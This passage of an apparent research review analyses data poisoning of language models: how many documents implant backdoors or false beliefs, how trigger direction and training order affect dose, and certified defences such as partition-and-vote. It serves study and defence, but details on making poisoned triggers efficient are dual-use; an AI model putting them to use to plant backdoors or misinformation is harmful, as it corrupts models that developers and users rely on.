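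Feature learning can greatly reduce the amount of poisoned data an attacker needs. Suppose the classes are far enough apart for a clean model to be 93% accurate. For the attack to succeed 90% of the time, πα²T² must be about 6.3 with fixed features, or πα⁴T⁴ about 12.6 with learned ones. If αT is 40, the attacker needs about 3,900 poisoned examples per million in the class with fixed features, but only 4.9 per million with learned ones. Feature learning may therefore be part of why backdoors need hundreds of documents and not hundreds of thousands.

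Seddik and Seddik's law does not predict the near-constant count, although they present it as its theoretical counterpart. If the trigger's strength stays the same, π must too under their law, so 20 times as much clean data needs 20 times as much poison, or 5,000 documents instead of 250. To keep the count at 250, the attacker would have to make the trigger 20^(1/4) = 2.1 times as strong with learned features, or √20 = 4.5 times with fixed ones. But Souly and colleagues used the same trigger and the same kind of document in every pretraining run. Seddik and Seddik also treat the training set as infinite, so their equations don't include the number of examples.

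Dilution matters in this model because the clean data vary in every direction, including the trigger's. The formula for T is √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v), where Σ is the covariance of the clean data within a class. If the data vary independently along v with standard deviation s, then T = 1/s, so T is large where the clean data vary least. The paper's verbal description reverses this, calling T large for a trigger that points where the data already vary and claiming that such triggers need less poison. The formula is more reliable than the description because the theorems use it. It also agrees with an earlier result by Wang and colleagues, which Peinemann and colleagues cite, that for normally distributed data a backdoor works best in the direction of smallest variance.

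Under the corrected reading of the law, reducing s from 1 to 0.1 makes T ten times as large, which cuts the required share 10,000-fold when features are learned. As s approaches zero, so does the required share, for a trigger of any strength and with either kind of feature. That limit corresponds to a trigger absent from clean text. The empty direction therefore lets the attack escape dilution, and feature learning only makes the attack more efficient.

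The mistaken description also affected the experiments. To imitate a stealthy attacker, Seddik and Seddik put the trigger in the direction of greatest variance, which requires the most poisoned data under their formula. The exponents were still close to the predicted ones, both on artificial data and on data modelled on three sets of images. But the experiments poisoned between 1% and 36% of the class, and even 1% of one class is about 3,000 times the share that was enough in the largest gibberish run.

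### Learning rate, batches and order

If a backdoor builds up step by step, its cost should depend on how the developer trains. In the log-odds model, the number of documents is inversely proportional to η, so doubling the learning rate should halve it. Souly and colleagues varied the learning rate when they taught GPT-3.5-turbo to switch to German, using 1,000 examples and one example per step. As they raised the rate 16-fold, the number of poisoned examples needed for a success rate above 80% fell from 90 to 20. Inverse proportionality would have brought it down to about 6. Between these two extremes, the number fell roughly as the square root of the learning rate. (The range of 50 to 90 for the same task came from varying the size of the dataset at a single learning rate.)

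Llama also needed more poisoned examples at lower learning rates, while Pythia was less sensitive to the rate. When the team trained three snapshots at the learning rates of the original run, instead of one low rate for all, the attack still took roughly the same number of poisoned batches, though results at the highest rate were noisier. The team did not test the effect of the learning rate in the 72 gibberish runs, so the figure of 250 may partly reflect the rates they used.

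The Pythia runs also show that the effect of poisoned examples depends on more than their total number. Each batch held 1,024 examples. The team poisoned 10%, 25% or 50% of the examples in some batches and inserted these batches at every step, every second step or every fifth step. For a given percentage, the spacing hardly affected the number of poisoned examples needed. Higher percentages, however, required more poisoned examples and only slightly fewer steps. If only the total had mattered, raising the percentage from 10% to 50% would have cut the number of steps fivefold.

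This fits the team's suggestion that the number of successive poisoned steps matters. One possible reason is that common optimisers rescale each gradient according to the size of recent ones, so five times as much poison in a batch need not produce a step five times as large. Capping the gradient's length would have a similar effect. The team tested neither explanation, but either would make poisoned documents more effective when spread across batches than when grouped in one.

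The order of training matters partly because the learning rate, η, usually changes. In the log-odds model, each poisoned document adds about η to the log-odds while the behaviour is still rare. If the learning rate falls linearly to zero, documents spread evenly through training are trained at half the starting rate on average. Documents in the last 1% are trained at an average of only 0.5% of the starting rate, so the attacker would need 200 times as many as at the starting rate. Llama's fine-tuning fits this pattern, since a falling rate made little difference to evenly spread poison but made poison at the end ineffective.

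With a constant rate, 100 poisoned examples at the end of training were enough, but 20 were not. The paper is inconsistent about poison at the start, since its text gives 20 examples as enough but a figure caption describes early poison as mostly ineffective. Later clean training can erase a backdoor, so the result may depend on when the backdoor was measured.

### The fitted formulas

Souly and colleagues also used symbolic regression to look for formulas that relate the success rate to the number of poisoned examples, m, and the dataset size, n. In symbolic regression, a program searches combinations of arithmetic, powers and logarithms for a short formula that fits the data.

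| Experiment | Fitted attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, harmful requests | 0.86 · n^(−0.86^m) |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, switching to German | (2/n)^(0.9^m) |
| Pythia 6.9B, switching to German | 0.0047^(0.37^m) |

In the second formula, the success rate starts at 2/n with no poison, and each poisoned example then reduces minus its logarithm by 10%. To reach a success rate s, the attacker needs

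m = ln[ ln(n/2) / ln(1/s) ] / ln(1/0.9).

The number of poisoned examples needed depends on the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset size, so it grows very slowly. For a success rate of 80%, the formula gives 32 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000, 35 in 10,000 and 37 in 100,000. It would give 43 in a billion, but the experiments don't support extending the formula that far.

These numbers are too low. In the actual runs, the success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, but the formula gives 97% at 50 in the smallest dataset. Rounding could explain the gap. If the fitted constant was 0.94, rounded to 0.9 in the paper, the three figures become 54, 59 and 63, which agree with the runs. The formula is a poor guide to the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs, because changing one constant by 0.04 nearly doubles its answer.

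The other two formulas also have problems. The Llama formula can never exceed 86%, yet one of the team's own models complied with 96% of triggered harmful requests. The paper defines the count in the Pythia formula as the number of poisoned samples, but the formula makes sense only if it counts fully poisoned batches. Four batches then give a success rate of 90%, as in the experiment. If the formula counted samples, four samples would give that rate, but the runs used about 4,000.

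The double logarithm is also weak evidence about how the requirement grows. The search was meant to choose the simplest formula that included the dataset size, so n appears partly because of that rule, although the Pythia formula contains no n. A power law with m growing as n^0.034 would give almost the same three numbers for GPT-3.5-turbo. Souly and colleagues warn that small changes to the data or the permitted operations can produce a different equation.

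### Larger models and harder behaviours

Larger models may need less poison. In the 0.1% runs of Hu and colleagues, agents of every size had the same training data, so the comparison isolates size. The command backdoor with the file-path trigger succeeded far more often in the larger agents. Results varied widely by random seed at the smaller sizes. The three runs at 1.7 billion parameters ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%, while those at 4 billion ranged from 87.9% to 96.7%. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models better retain a rare association through later training. They did not measure how many documents each size would need.

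Such an advantage could hide some dilution in the gibberish experiment, because the larger models also had larger corpora. The runs that varied the corpus at one model size limit this possibility but don't exclude it. The 600-million-parameter model needed more than 100 documents with 6 billion tokens and no more than 250 with 24 billion. The requirement could therefore have grown by a factor of up to 2.5 while the corpus grew fourfold, or roughly as the two-thirds power of N. The fine-tuning experiments make such a steep rise less likely, since they kept the model fixed while the dataset grew a hundredfold.

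The number of poisoned examples an attack needs also depends on the rule that defines the trigger. Kaneko (2026) points out in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that training a model to recognise a trigger from labelled examples is a way of learning the trigger's rule. A poisoning attack therefore needs at least as many examples as its training method needs to learn that rule, and it cannot implant a rule that no efficient method can learn.

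Kaneko tested two secret rules on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023, and the implanted behaviour was producing one fixed hostile sentence. Under the simple rule, the model had to produce the sentence if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the complex rule, it had to produce the sentence if the sum of all 16 numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight, left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. The table gives the range of accuracy across the four models on new inputs, where guessing scores 50%.

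| Triggered training examples | One secret position | Weighted sum of all 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49–52% | 49–51% |
| 100 | 53–62% | 48–51% |
| 1,000 | 68–83% | 49–52% |
| 10,000 | 86–94% | 50–51% |

With 10,000 triggered examples, the models scored 82% to 87% on the training data for the complex rule, so they had memorised many of the examples without learning the rule. Fine-tuning took thousands of examples to teach even the simple rule, although someone who knew the form of the rule could usually find the right position from ten labelled examples, because a wrong position agrees with a random label only half the time. The number of poisoned examples needed therefore can't be predicted by counting the possible rules, because it also depends on how efficiently gradient descent learns the rule.

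In a more conventional test, Kaneko used triggers made of one to ten strings, all of which had to be present. Some untriggered examples contained all but one of the strings, so the model could not succeed by reacting to a single string. The model needed more examples to reach 95% accuracy when the trigger had more strings. The gibberish trigger was a single fixed string, the easiest of these cases.

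A behaviour can also be harder to implant if it requires exact tokens, as a command does and gibberish does not. Suppose a command is 20 tokens long, and each token starts with a probability of one in a million and is learned separately. For the whole command to appear 90% of the time, each token needs a probability of 99.5%. In the log-odds model with η at 0.1, that takes about 2,100 documents instead of 250. This exaggerates the difficulty, because a model that has seen many ordinary commands can predict much of a new one from its beginning. The calculation still suggests why the command backdoors of Hu and colleagues and of Pallakonda and colleagues, the latter needing at least 750 examples, were harder to implant than gibberish. But those experiments also used different training methods and learning rates from the gibberish runs, so they do not isolate the effect of complexity.

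A comparison within one experiment avoids that problem. *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated* (2025) describes an attack on models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The poison teaches the model to drop the problem it was given and start solving another. With 70 poisoned examples for each of three sets of problems, the model switched problems in its reasoning in about 64% of cases. Its final answers changed much less often. The share of poisoned answers rose from 3.25% to 14% as the poisoned share of the data rose from 5.7% to 17.4%. Switching problems takes only one sentence of reasoning, but the answer changes only if the model stays with the wrong problem to the end.

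## Does a fixed number suffice when clean data say the opposite?

If a trigger never occurs in clean text, no clean document shows what should follow it. A false belief that Marseille is the capital of France is a contested behaviour, meaning that many clean documents contradict it on the same inputs, here the web pages that name Paris. If local contamination governs the outcome, the attack's success should depend on the ratio of the m false documents to the c clean ones that contradict them. Since c normally grows with the corpus, m would have to grow too.

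The log-odds model gives the same prediction when training mixes the two kinds of document. Each false document raises the log-odds of the false answer by η(1 − p), and each true one lowers them by ηp. These effects balance when p equals the local contamination, m/(m + c), so the false answer becomes more likely than the true one only when m exceeds c.

The number of false documents needed depends heavily on the order of training. Suppose a model starts at even odds between Paris and a false answer, then trains on 200,000 documents that name Paris, followed by false documents alone. With η at 0.1, the true documents lower the probability of the false answer to about 1 in 20,000. Only 109 false documents then bring it back to one half, whereas a mixture would need 200,000. Doubling c, the number of true documents, adds just seven to the 109, because the earlier documents matter only through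 the log-odds they leave behind. The figure of 109 depends on an arbitrary η, but the contrast is important because most experiments on false beliefs start from a finished model.

### Contradictions within one corpus

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models from scratch on mathematical problems with both correct and incorrect solutions. In some corpora, one false rule produced all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem, while in others the errors were random.

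When correct solutions and solutions from one false rule were equally common, models with 3.5 to 86 million parameters showed no preference for the truth. The correct solution received 46.7% to 49.3% of the probability that the two shared, counting only pairs of equal length. Models with up to 3 billion parameters also came out close to 50%. When the false rule supplied 60% of the solutions, models found the false solution likelier in 72% of pairs, and at 80% they did so in 90% of pairs. (These are shares of pairs, not probabilities. A model that matched the frequencies perfectly would favour the commoner solution every time.)

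Random errors had less effect than you would expect from their number. The table shows results for models with 86 million parameters. The last column is the share of probability that the models assigned to all the wrong solutions the error generator could have produced.

| Random errors per correct solution | Wrong solutions as a share of the data | Probability on wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 43.7% |
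| 2 | 67% | 55.1% |
| 4 | 80% | 63.9% |

An attacker who spreads false documents across different claims also weakens each claim. If m false documents support k different claims equally, each claim has m/k documents, and the true answer remains the most likely single answer until m/k exceeds c. Krestnikov at first mistook this effect for a preference for truth, because the correct solution's success rate in pairwise comparisons rose from 47% to 79% when two false rules replaced one. But the total probability on wrong solutions had barely changed, and Krestnikov withdrew the claim that models filter out a false system more strongly when it takes longer to describe.

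The predictability of the errors seems to matter more. In models with 474 million parameters, the correct solution's share was 54.9% against random errors but 43.4% when the error could be predicted from one digit of the problem. Coherence does not fully explain the results either, because in a differently built corpus one consistent false rule received 44.4% of the probability, less than the truth did.

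Pretrained language models can also split between two answers. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) describes four models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters, fine-tuned on conflicting answers to the same questions. The mean probabilities of the two answers were 0.43 and 0.41 in GPT-2 XL and 0.36 and 0.37 in Qwen3-4B. The ratio rule predicts such a split when both answers are equally common.

### Changing the false share

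Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, tested the ratio of false to correct statements on 52 well-known facts. They continued pretraining Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on statements about these facts, written as news, forum posts and other kinds of text. Some statements gave the correct answer and others a plausible false one, such as 1922 for the end of the First World War. They varied the share of false statements from 10% to 100%.

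If the models matched frequencies, the log-odds of the false answer would be ln(m/c). The table compares this value with the log-odds that Churina and colleagues measured in the last layer of the 3-billion-parameter model. They measured the first token of each answer and averaged over the facts.

| False share | False answers, all model sizes | Predicted log-odds | Measured log-odds, 3 billion parameters |
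|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% | −2.2 | −4 to −3 |
| 50% | 27–33% | 0 | 1.5 |
| 90% | over 55% | 2.2 | 4.5 |
| 100% | over 55% | no limit | 7.3 |

As the false answer's share rose from 10% to 90%, its measured log-odds rose by about 8, more than the 4.4 that frequency matching predicts. At 50%, the average log-odds favoured the false answer, but the models gave it less than a third of the time. A few facts with very large shifts could explain this mismatch, since susceptibility varied widely between facts. Also, roughly a quarter to a third of the answers matched neither candidate.

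However, the corpus contained only these statements, so every increase in the false count reduced the true count. Raising the false share from 50% to 90% multiplied the number of false statements by 1.8 and divided the number of true ones by 5. The full collection, from which the 52 facts came, averages about 700 statements per fact. At that average, a 10% share means 70 false statements and 630 true ones. The 70 may have failed because the 630 outweighed them, or because 70 were too few to override what the model had already learned. Training on the same 70 without the 630 would have distinguished these explanations.

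### False beliefs from pretraining

Most pretraining tests used one dose or one corpus size. Zhang and colleagues tested four attacks at 0.1% of the training tokens, including one that implanted false beliefs. Its poisoned documents were conversations that always favoured one side of a comparison. Fifty of the comparisons were between products, and 50 were factual questions for which the favoured answer was wrong. Unlike a backdoor, the attack needed no trigger. Its effect persisted through chat training, and the 7-billion-parameter model still answered that Texas was smaller than California. But 0.1% of 100 billion tokens is 100 million, or an average of a million per comparison. A million tokens is more than twice what the whole gibberish backdoor needed. Zhang and colleagues tried smaller doses only for gibberish, so their results do not give a threshold for false beliefs.

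Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, used much less poison. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens with vaccine misinformation, in about 2,000 articles. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that this raised harmful completions by 4.8% without changing results on standard language benchmarks. Kowatek's *It’s remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs* reports that over 7% of answers were harmful at this dose of 0.001%, and over 10% at ten times the dose. Some of those answers would have been harmful without any poison.

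These results are weak evidence that a small number of documents can defeat a vast amount of clean text, because the poison made the model somewhat worse, whereas a successful backdoor controls nearly every triggered answer. The amount of opposing text is also uncertain. Kowatek reports an average of well over 200,000 mentions per topic across the study's 60 medical topics. If every mention counted as one contradicting document, 2,000 articles would make up about 1% of the relevant text. But a page about booking a vaccination does not contradict a false claim about side effects. If only 20,000 mentions contradicted the claim, the local contamination would be 9%. The right value of c depends on the claim, and counting mentions of a topic can greatly overstate it.

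Alber and colleagues estimated that a similar attack on a model trained on 2 trillion tokens would take 40,000 articles, a figure that TechSpot quotes. They multiplied 2,000 articles by 20 because the corpus is 20 times as large. The ratio rule justifies this if text contradicting the misinformation also grows 20-fold, whereas under a fixed-count rule the attack would still take 2,000 articles. The estimate assumes that the number of articles needed grows in proportion to the corpus, so it isn't evidence that it does.

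### Overwriting a finished model

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used LoRA fine-tuning to implant false facts in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a finished chat model. They trained it on documents that another model had written as though the fact were true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. They tried 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 of these synthetic documents, each about 500 tokens long. The model typically began to answer in line with the false fact between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. Using still more documents helped implant claims that contradicted basic science, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance.

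The best predictor of success was the probability that the original model gave the false option in multiple-choice questions, which explained nearly 60% of the variation between facts on most measures. This fits the log-odds account of fine-tuning, in which earlier evidence determines the starting point. But plausibility depends on more than the number of contradicting documents. A false law of gravity, for example, also conflicts with many other things the model has learned. The experiment did not vary the original training data, which contained the documents that contradicted the facts, and the web pages in the mixture were not chosen to contradict them. The range of 2,000 to 10,000 therefore cannot show whether m must grow with c.

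The variety of documents also mattered, at least for implausible facts. Slocum and colleagues replaced 40,000 distinct documents with 2,000, which they repeated to keep the number of training steps the same. Plausible facts were implanted just as well, but belief in one implausible fact fell from 80% to 50%.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, also varied the number of documents per fact, but measured how readily a model accepts claims in its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about 40 false facts, placing a statement of the relevant fact before each document. They then put 80 different false facts in the prompt and recorded how often the model acted on them without citing the prompt. The rate was 0.08 before training, 0.21 with 1 or 10 documents per training fact, 0.28 with 100, and 0.32 with 500. (In the paper's text, 0.08 is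 listed as the rate for one document per fact, but in its table it is the rate for the original model.) Since none of the documents concerned the tested facts, the results do not show how many documents are needed to implant a belief.

A simpler falsehood took far less text to implant. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) continued training eight models, with 0.5 to 48 billion parameters, on false statements such as one naming Berlin as the capital of France. After 1,000 statements per country, the models preferred the false capital in 95.8% to 100% of direct comparisons. After 500, the two smallest Qwen2.5 models each still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. Each statement was a single sentence repeating one claim, so these counts are not comparable with Slocum and colleagues' document counts.

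Tian and Rizoiu also compared unrelated clean data with data that contradicted the false statements. In a version of the experiment with true and false statements side by side, the model named the false city on 121 of 165 prompts, and on 146 after further training on text that omitted the target countries. An equal amount of training on true statements brought its preference for the true capital to 98.8%. This supports the part of local contamination that concerns relevance, since only the contradicting text weakened the false belief. But the corrections came after the poison, so the result does not test a ratio within one corpus.

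### Correct answers and wrong decisions

The amount of poison needed also depends on what counts as a changed belief. Tian and Rizoiu had each model answer seven yes-or-no questions about which group of cities contained a country's capital. A fixed rule, which could correct one wrong answer, used the answers to choose one of the eight city cards on a board. After training on 1,000 false statements, the false capital won nearly all direct comparisons, but the rule chose it on only 2.7% to 21.3% of boards. That was 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than after training on true statements.

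Correcting a model's answer did not always correct the decision that depended on it. In one version, where false statements had replaced the true ones, later training on the truth restored a preference for the true capital in at least 96.4% of comparisons. But when the models then applied the rule, they chose the right card only 10.8% of the time, below the 12.5% expected by chance. Models that had never seen the false statements reached 88.4% after the same correction. This result comes from three runs of one model. When the false statements had appeared alongside true ones, accuracy after correction was 82.7%.

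Tian and Rizoiu found a similar separation with real misinformation about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police had reported legal action against 183 people, including 24 charged over deliberately lit fires, but Facebook posts claimed that 183 people had been arrested for arson. The researchers trained a Qwen3.5 model on data that included 100 passages from such posts, or 1.76% of the training tokens. Of the model's 36 answers, 15 contained a claim of arson arrests, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Only seven of the 15 gave the number 183.

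A further experiment varied the number and the wording separately. When passages described arrests for arson, 58.3% of answers repeated that claim if the passages gave the correct number, 24, and 66.7% did if they gave 183. When passages described charges instead, no answers claimed arrests for arson, whichever number the passages gave. A document can implant one of its claims and not another, so each claim has its own c. An article that corrects the number but repeats the claim of arson arrests would contradict the false number and reinforce the arson claim.

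As training continued, the model almost stopped reporting 183, but wrong decisions based on the number it gave rose from 78 to 86 out of 96. Models trained on neutral text made 68 errors, so the posts cannot account for most of these errors.

### An experiment that could settle it

Changing only the poisoned share of a dataset mixes several effects, so a decisive test would pretrain models from scratch and vary the number of false documents and the number of contradicting documents independently. It would also have to separate contradicting text from other clean text, because Clarke and colleagues found that clean data can make poison more effective. When they varied the poisoned share of a fixed-size dataset, the rate of German answers was zero with no poison, peaked at 58.7% with 30% poison, and returned to zero when all the data were poisoned.

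Invented facts, such as the founding years of imaginary towns, would remove differences in prior knowledge. For each town, the researchers would choose two years at random and call one true and the other false. They could give m and c each the values 0, 60, 250, 1,000 and 4,000, and assign ten towns at random to each of the 25 combinations. One training run could cover the whole grid, because each town would have its own m and c. The run would need 531,000 documents, or 106 million tokens at 200 tokens each. That is less than 1% of the 12 billion tokens on which Souly and colleagues trained their smallest model at the usual ratio.

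The table shows the probability of the false year that the ratio rule predicts.

| False documents | No contradicting documents | 60 | 250 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100% | 50% | 19% | 5.7% | 1.5% |
| 250 | 100% | 81% | 50% | 20% | 5.9% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 94% | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| 4,000 | 100% | 99% | 94% | 80% | 50% |

The probability would be the same across each row if only the number of false documents mattered. If only the ratio of false to true documents mattered, 250 false documents against 250 true ones would give the same result as 4,000 against 4,000. Both could matter, for example if a behaviour had to build up before it appeared. The first row would then fall below its predicted values even where nothing contradicted the false year.

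A second run with twice as much unrelated text would test whether the total size of the corpus matters. The ratio rule predicts no change. A third run could double both the unrelated text and the contradicting documents, as happens when developers collect more of the web, and leave the false documents unchanged. Here the rule predicts the same result as doubling c alone. Another run could place all the true documents before the false ones, to test whether c then matters only through its logarithm.

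The true and false documents would need the same mixture of styles, or the model might learn to rely on one style more than another. The towns might also affect one another, since training on 160 disputed founding years could make the model less certain of founding years in general. Repeating a few combinations with one town per run would show how large this effect is. Later experiments could use real facts of varying plausibility and test the model's decisions as well as its answers.

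## How many poisoned documents could the best defence tolerate?

The pretraining experiments used ordinary training, which does nothing to resist poison, so a different method might tolerate far more than 250 poisoned documents. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes a limit for every possible method. If even the most data-efficient method needs n clean examples to get a certain prediction right, then under the conjecture no defence that trains on N examples can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned ones for that prediction.

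The conjecture comes from an intuition about sampling. If N/n of the N examples are poisoned, a random sample of n contains one poisoned example on average, and the chance that it contains none is only about 37%. A learner that needs n examples therefore can't rely on drawing n clean ones. This doesn't prove the conjecture, because a defence can compare many samples. The conjecture assumes a strong attacker, who knows the distribution of the clean data and can remove examples as well as add them.

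Wang and colleagues proved bounds of this kind for three idealised tasks. In the first, the learner memorises the labels of K unrelated inputs, all equally common. It needs about K examples to have a good chance of seeing the input in question, and an attacker can defeat any defence by altering about N/K examples. The same bounds hold for the second task, in which the learner can already sort the inputs into K groups and only has to learn each group's label. In the third, each class follows a normal distribution, and the bounds also depend on how much closer the input is to the centre of its own class than to the centre of the next closest class.

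The memorisation task is another form of local contamination. If one document in a million is about some fact, a learner needs about a million documents to see that fact once. A corpus of 155 million documents could then tolerate about 155 poisoned ones, which is also the number of genuine documents about that fact.

However, the relation between n and the tolerable dose fails for some noisy tasks. For example, a learner might have to name the likelier side of a coin that lands heads 51% of the time. The learner needs about 10,000 tosses for the majority to be right 98% of the time, so with a million tosses N/n is 100. But a million tosses give about 510,000 heads, and an attacker would have to change about 10,000 tosses to overturn that majority. The ratio between these two numbers grows as the coin gets closer to fair, so multiplying N/n by a constant can't correct the estimate. Text is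 noisy too, so N/n may be too pessimistic for language models.

Where the conjecture holds, the best defence tolerates a fixed share of the corpus, about 1/n, because n is fixed for a given task. The number of poisoned documents it can withstand therefore grows with the corpus. Under ordinary training, 250 documents implanted the gibberish backdoor at every corpus size, so the gap between ordinary training and the best possible defence should widen as corpora grow.

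The conjecture concerns one prediction at a time, and Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, argue that it overstates the danger to overall accuracy. An attacker can tailor poison to spoil one prediction, but must use a single set of poisoned examples to spoil thousands. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs, a defence that the conjecture implies is close to optimal could not guarantee any correct answers against 250 poisoned examples. Yet the best known attacks, with six times as much poison, lowered an undefended network's accuracy only from 95% to 81%. Stronger attacks may exist, although Suya and colleagues doubt that any could bring accuracy to zero with 250 examples. They also point out that n is usually unknown. A backdoor is closer to the case the conjecture describes,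 because all the poison is meant to implant one behaviour on one kind of input.

### When the attacker knows the target

Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, studied attackers who know which input they want the model to get wrong. They showed that if the number of poisoned examples grows more slowly than the training set, so that the poisoned share shrinks towards zero, a learner can still learn whatever it could learn from clean data. In that case it can also certify a prediction, which means proving that the prediction stays the same under any attack up to a stated size. If the number of poisoned examples grows in proportion to the training set, the attacker can drive the error rate towards 100% on some tasks.

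A fixed count of 250 poisoned documents is easy to defend against under this theorem, because their share of the corpus shrinks toward zero as the corpus grows. A developer could split the corpus into 501 parts, train a model on each and take the majority answer. The poisoned documents could reach at most 250 parts, so at least 251 models would be trained on clean data, and these would become more accurate as the corpus grew. However, the theorem assumes that some rule fits the clean data perfectly, which is not true of text.

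*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) shows that when the poisoned share ε is fixed, the best achievable error is of order Vε, where V is the VC dimension, the measure of a learner's flexibility also used in Manoj and Blum's theorem. The error here is the share of inputs on which an attacker could force a mistake by choosing poison for that input alone. In the largest gibberish run, ε was 1.6 per million, so keeping the error below 1% would require V below about 6,000, ignoring constants. If V is in the billions for a large language model, the bound guarantees nothing.

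Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) proved in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* that noise raises the unavoidable extra error to about √(Vε), ignoring logarithmic factors. They explain the result with V coins, each with its own unknown bias and 1/V of the training tosses. An attacker who knows which coin the learner will have to predict puts all the poisoned data into that coin's tosses and so controls a share Vε of them, which is local contamination again. The proof has to choose the biases at random so that the other coins give no information about the target.

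A learner can reach this rate only by using randomness. Hanneke and colleagues had already shown that, on some noisy tasks, an attacker can force any learner that doesn't use randomness to make at least twice the smallest error possible on clean data. For example, a learner might have to predict the next toss of a fair coin from a million earlier tosses. The number of heads is usually within 1,000 of half a million, so an attacker who knows how the next toss will land and can change slightly more than 1,000 of the earlier ones can nearly always put the majority on the wrong side. A learner that always predicts the majority side would then be wrong nearly every time instead of half the time. Such a small change hardly affects a learner whose chance of predicting heads rises gradually with the share of heads.

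### Splitting the data and voting

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, turned the idea of a majority vote into a practical defence for image classifiers. It works in four steps:

1. Compute a hash of each training example, a number that depends only on the example's own content, and use it to assign the example to one of k parts.
2. Train a separate model on each part, with fixed random seeds, so that the same part always produces the same model.
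3. Give a new input to all k models and return the most common answer.
4. Subtract the runner-up's votes from the winner's, halve the difference and round down. The result is the certificate.

An added example enters only one part, so it can change only one model's vote. At worst, that vote moves from the winner to the runner-up and reduces the lead by two, which is why the lead is halved. (If a tie would go to the runner-up, one vote is first subtracted from the lead.) If eleven models split 8 to 3, the lead is 5, so two poisoned examples cannot change the answer, but three could. If all eleven agree, the certificate is 5. The median of eleven thermometers likewise withstood five false readings and broke down at the sixth.

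The hash must depend only on the example itself, because if it depended on the example's position in a list, adding one example could move all the others into different parts. Adding or removing an example counts as one change, but replacing one counts as two, because the old version may leave one part and the new version may enter another. A developer can calculate the certificate without a clean corpus. A certificate of 250 means that adding or removing up to 250 examples would not change the answer, so if the corpus already contains 250 poisoned documents, training without them would have given the same answer.

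The certificate is a number of examples and can never exceed k/2. The number of examples also predicted whether the gibberish attack succeeded. The table gives Levine and Feizi's results for handwritten digits (MNIST), photographs (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). The last column gives the largest attack size at which at least half of the test images kept a certified correct answer.

| Dataset | Training images | Parts | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate |
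|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

Voting can be accurate even when each model is very weak. With 3,000 parts, each MNIST model was trained on about 20 images and was right only half the time, but the combined vote was right 93% of the time. On the harder datasets, more parts raised the certificate's upper limit of k/2 but lowered the certificate itself, because the weaker models' votes agreed less often.

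*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) refines this method by splitting the data into k × d smaller parts and giving each part to d of the k × d models. A poisoned example then reaches d models, but each has a smaller share of the vote. Some of those d models were not voting for the winner anyway, so the attacker gains less from controlling them. On CIFAR-10 with k = 50 and d = 32, the share of test images with a correct answer certified against ten poisoned examples rose from 46.4% to 50.3%, but this required training 1,600 models instead of 50.

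If the Lethal Dose Conjecture is right, splitting and voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence. Splitting N training examples into parts of n gives N/n voters, and the certificate is N/n times half the winner's lead, measured as a share of the votes. The constant can be large. The 50 CIFAR-10 models each learned from 1,000 images, so N/n was 50, but the median certificate was 9.

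The defence therefore gets stronger if its models can learn from fewer examples. Wang and colleagues trained the models on automatically altered copies of the images, a standard way to get more out of little data. The CIFAR-10 models then needed half as many images for the same accuracy, and the traffic-sign models a quarter to a third as many. This made it possible to split the training data into more parts, and the number of poisoned examples that the vote could withstand roughly doubled on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled on traffic signs.

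### The price of certifying against 250 documents

A certificate against 250 added documents needs a lead of at least 500 votes, or 501 if a tie would go to the runner-up. A developer would therefore need at least 501 parts to cover both cases, and with only 501, every model would have to agree. For the largest gibberish run, each part would hold about 519 million of the 260 billion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 26 million parameters, about one twenty-third the size of the smallest model in the experiment. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of parts.

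| Parts | Highest possible certificate | Tokens in each part | Chinchilla-optimal parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 87 billion | 4.3 billion |
| 21 | 10 | 12.4 billion | 620 million |
| 101 | 50 | 2.6 billion | 129 million |
| 501 | 250 | 519 million | 26 million |
| 1,001 | 500 | 260 million | 13 million |

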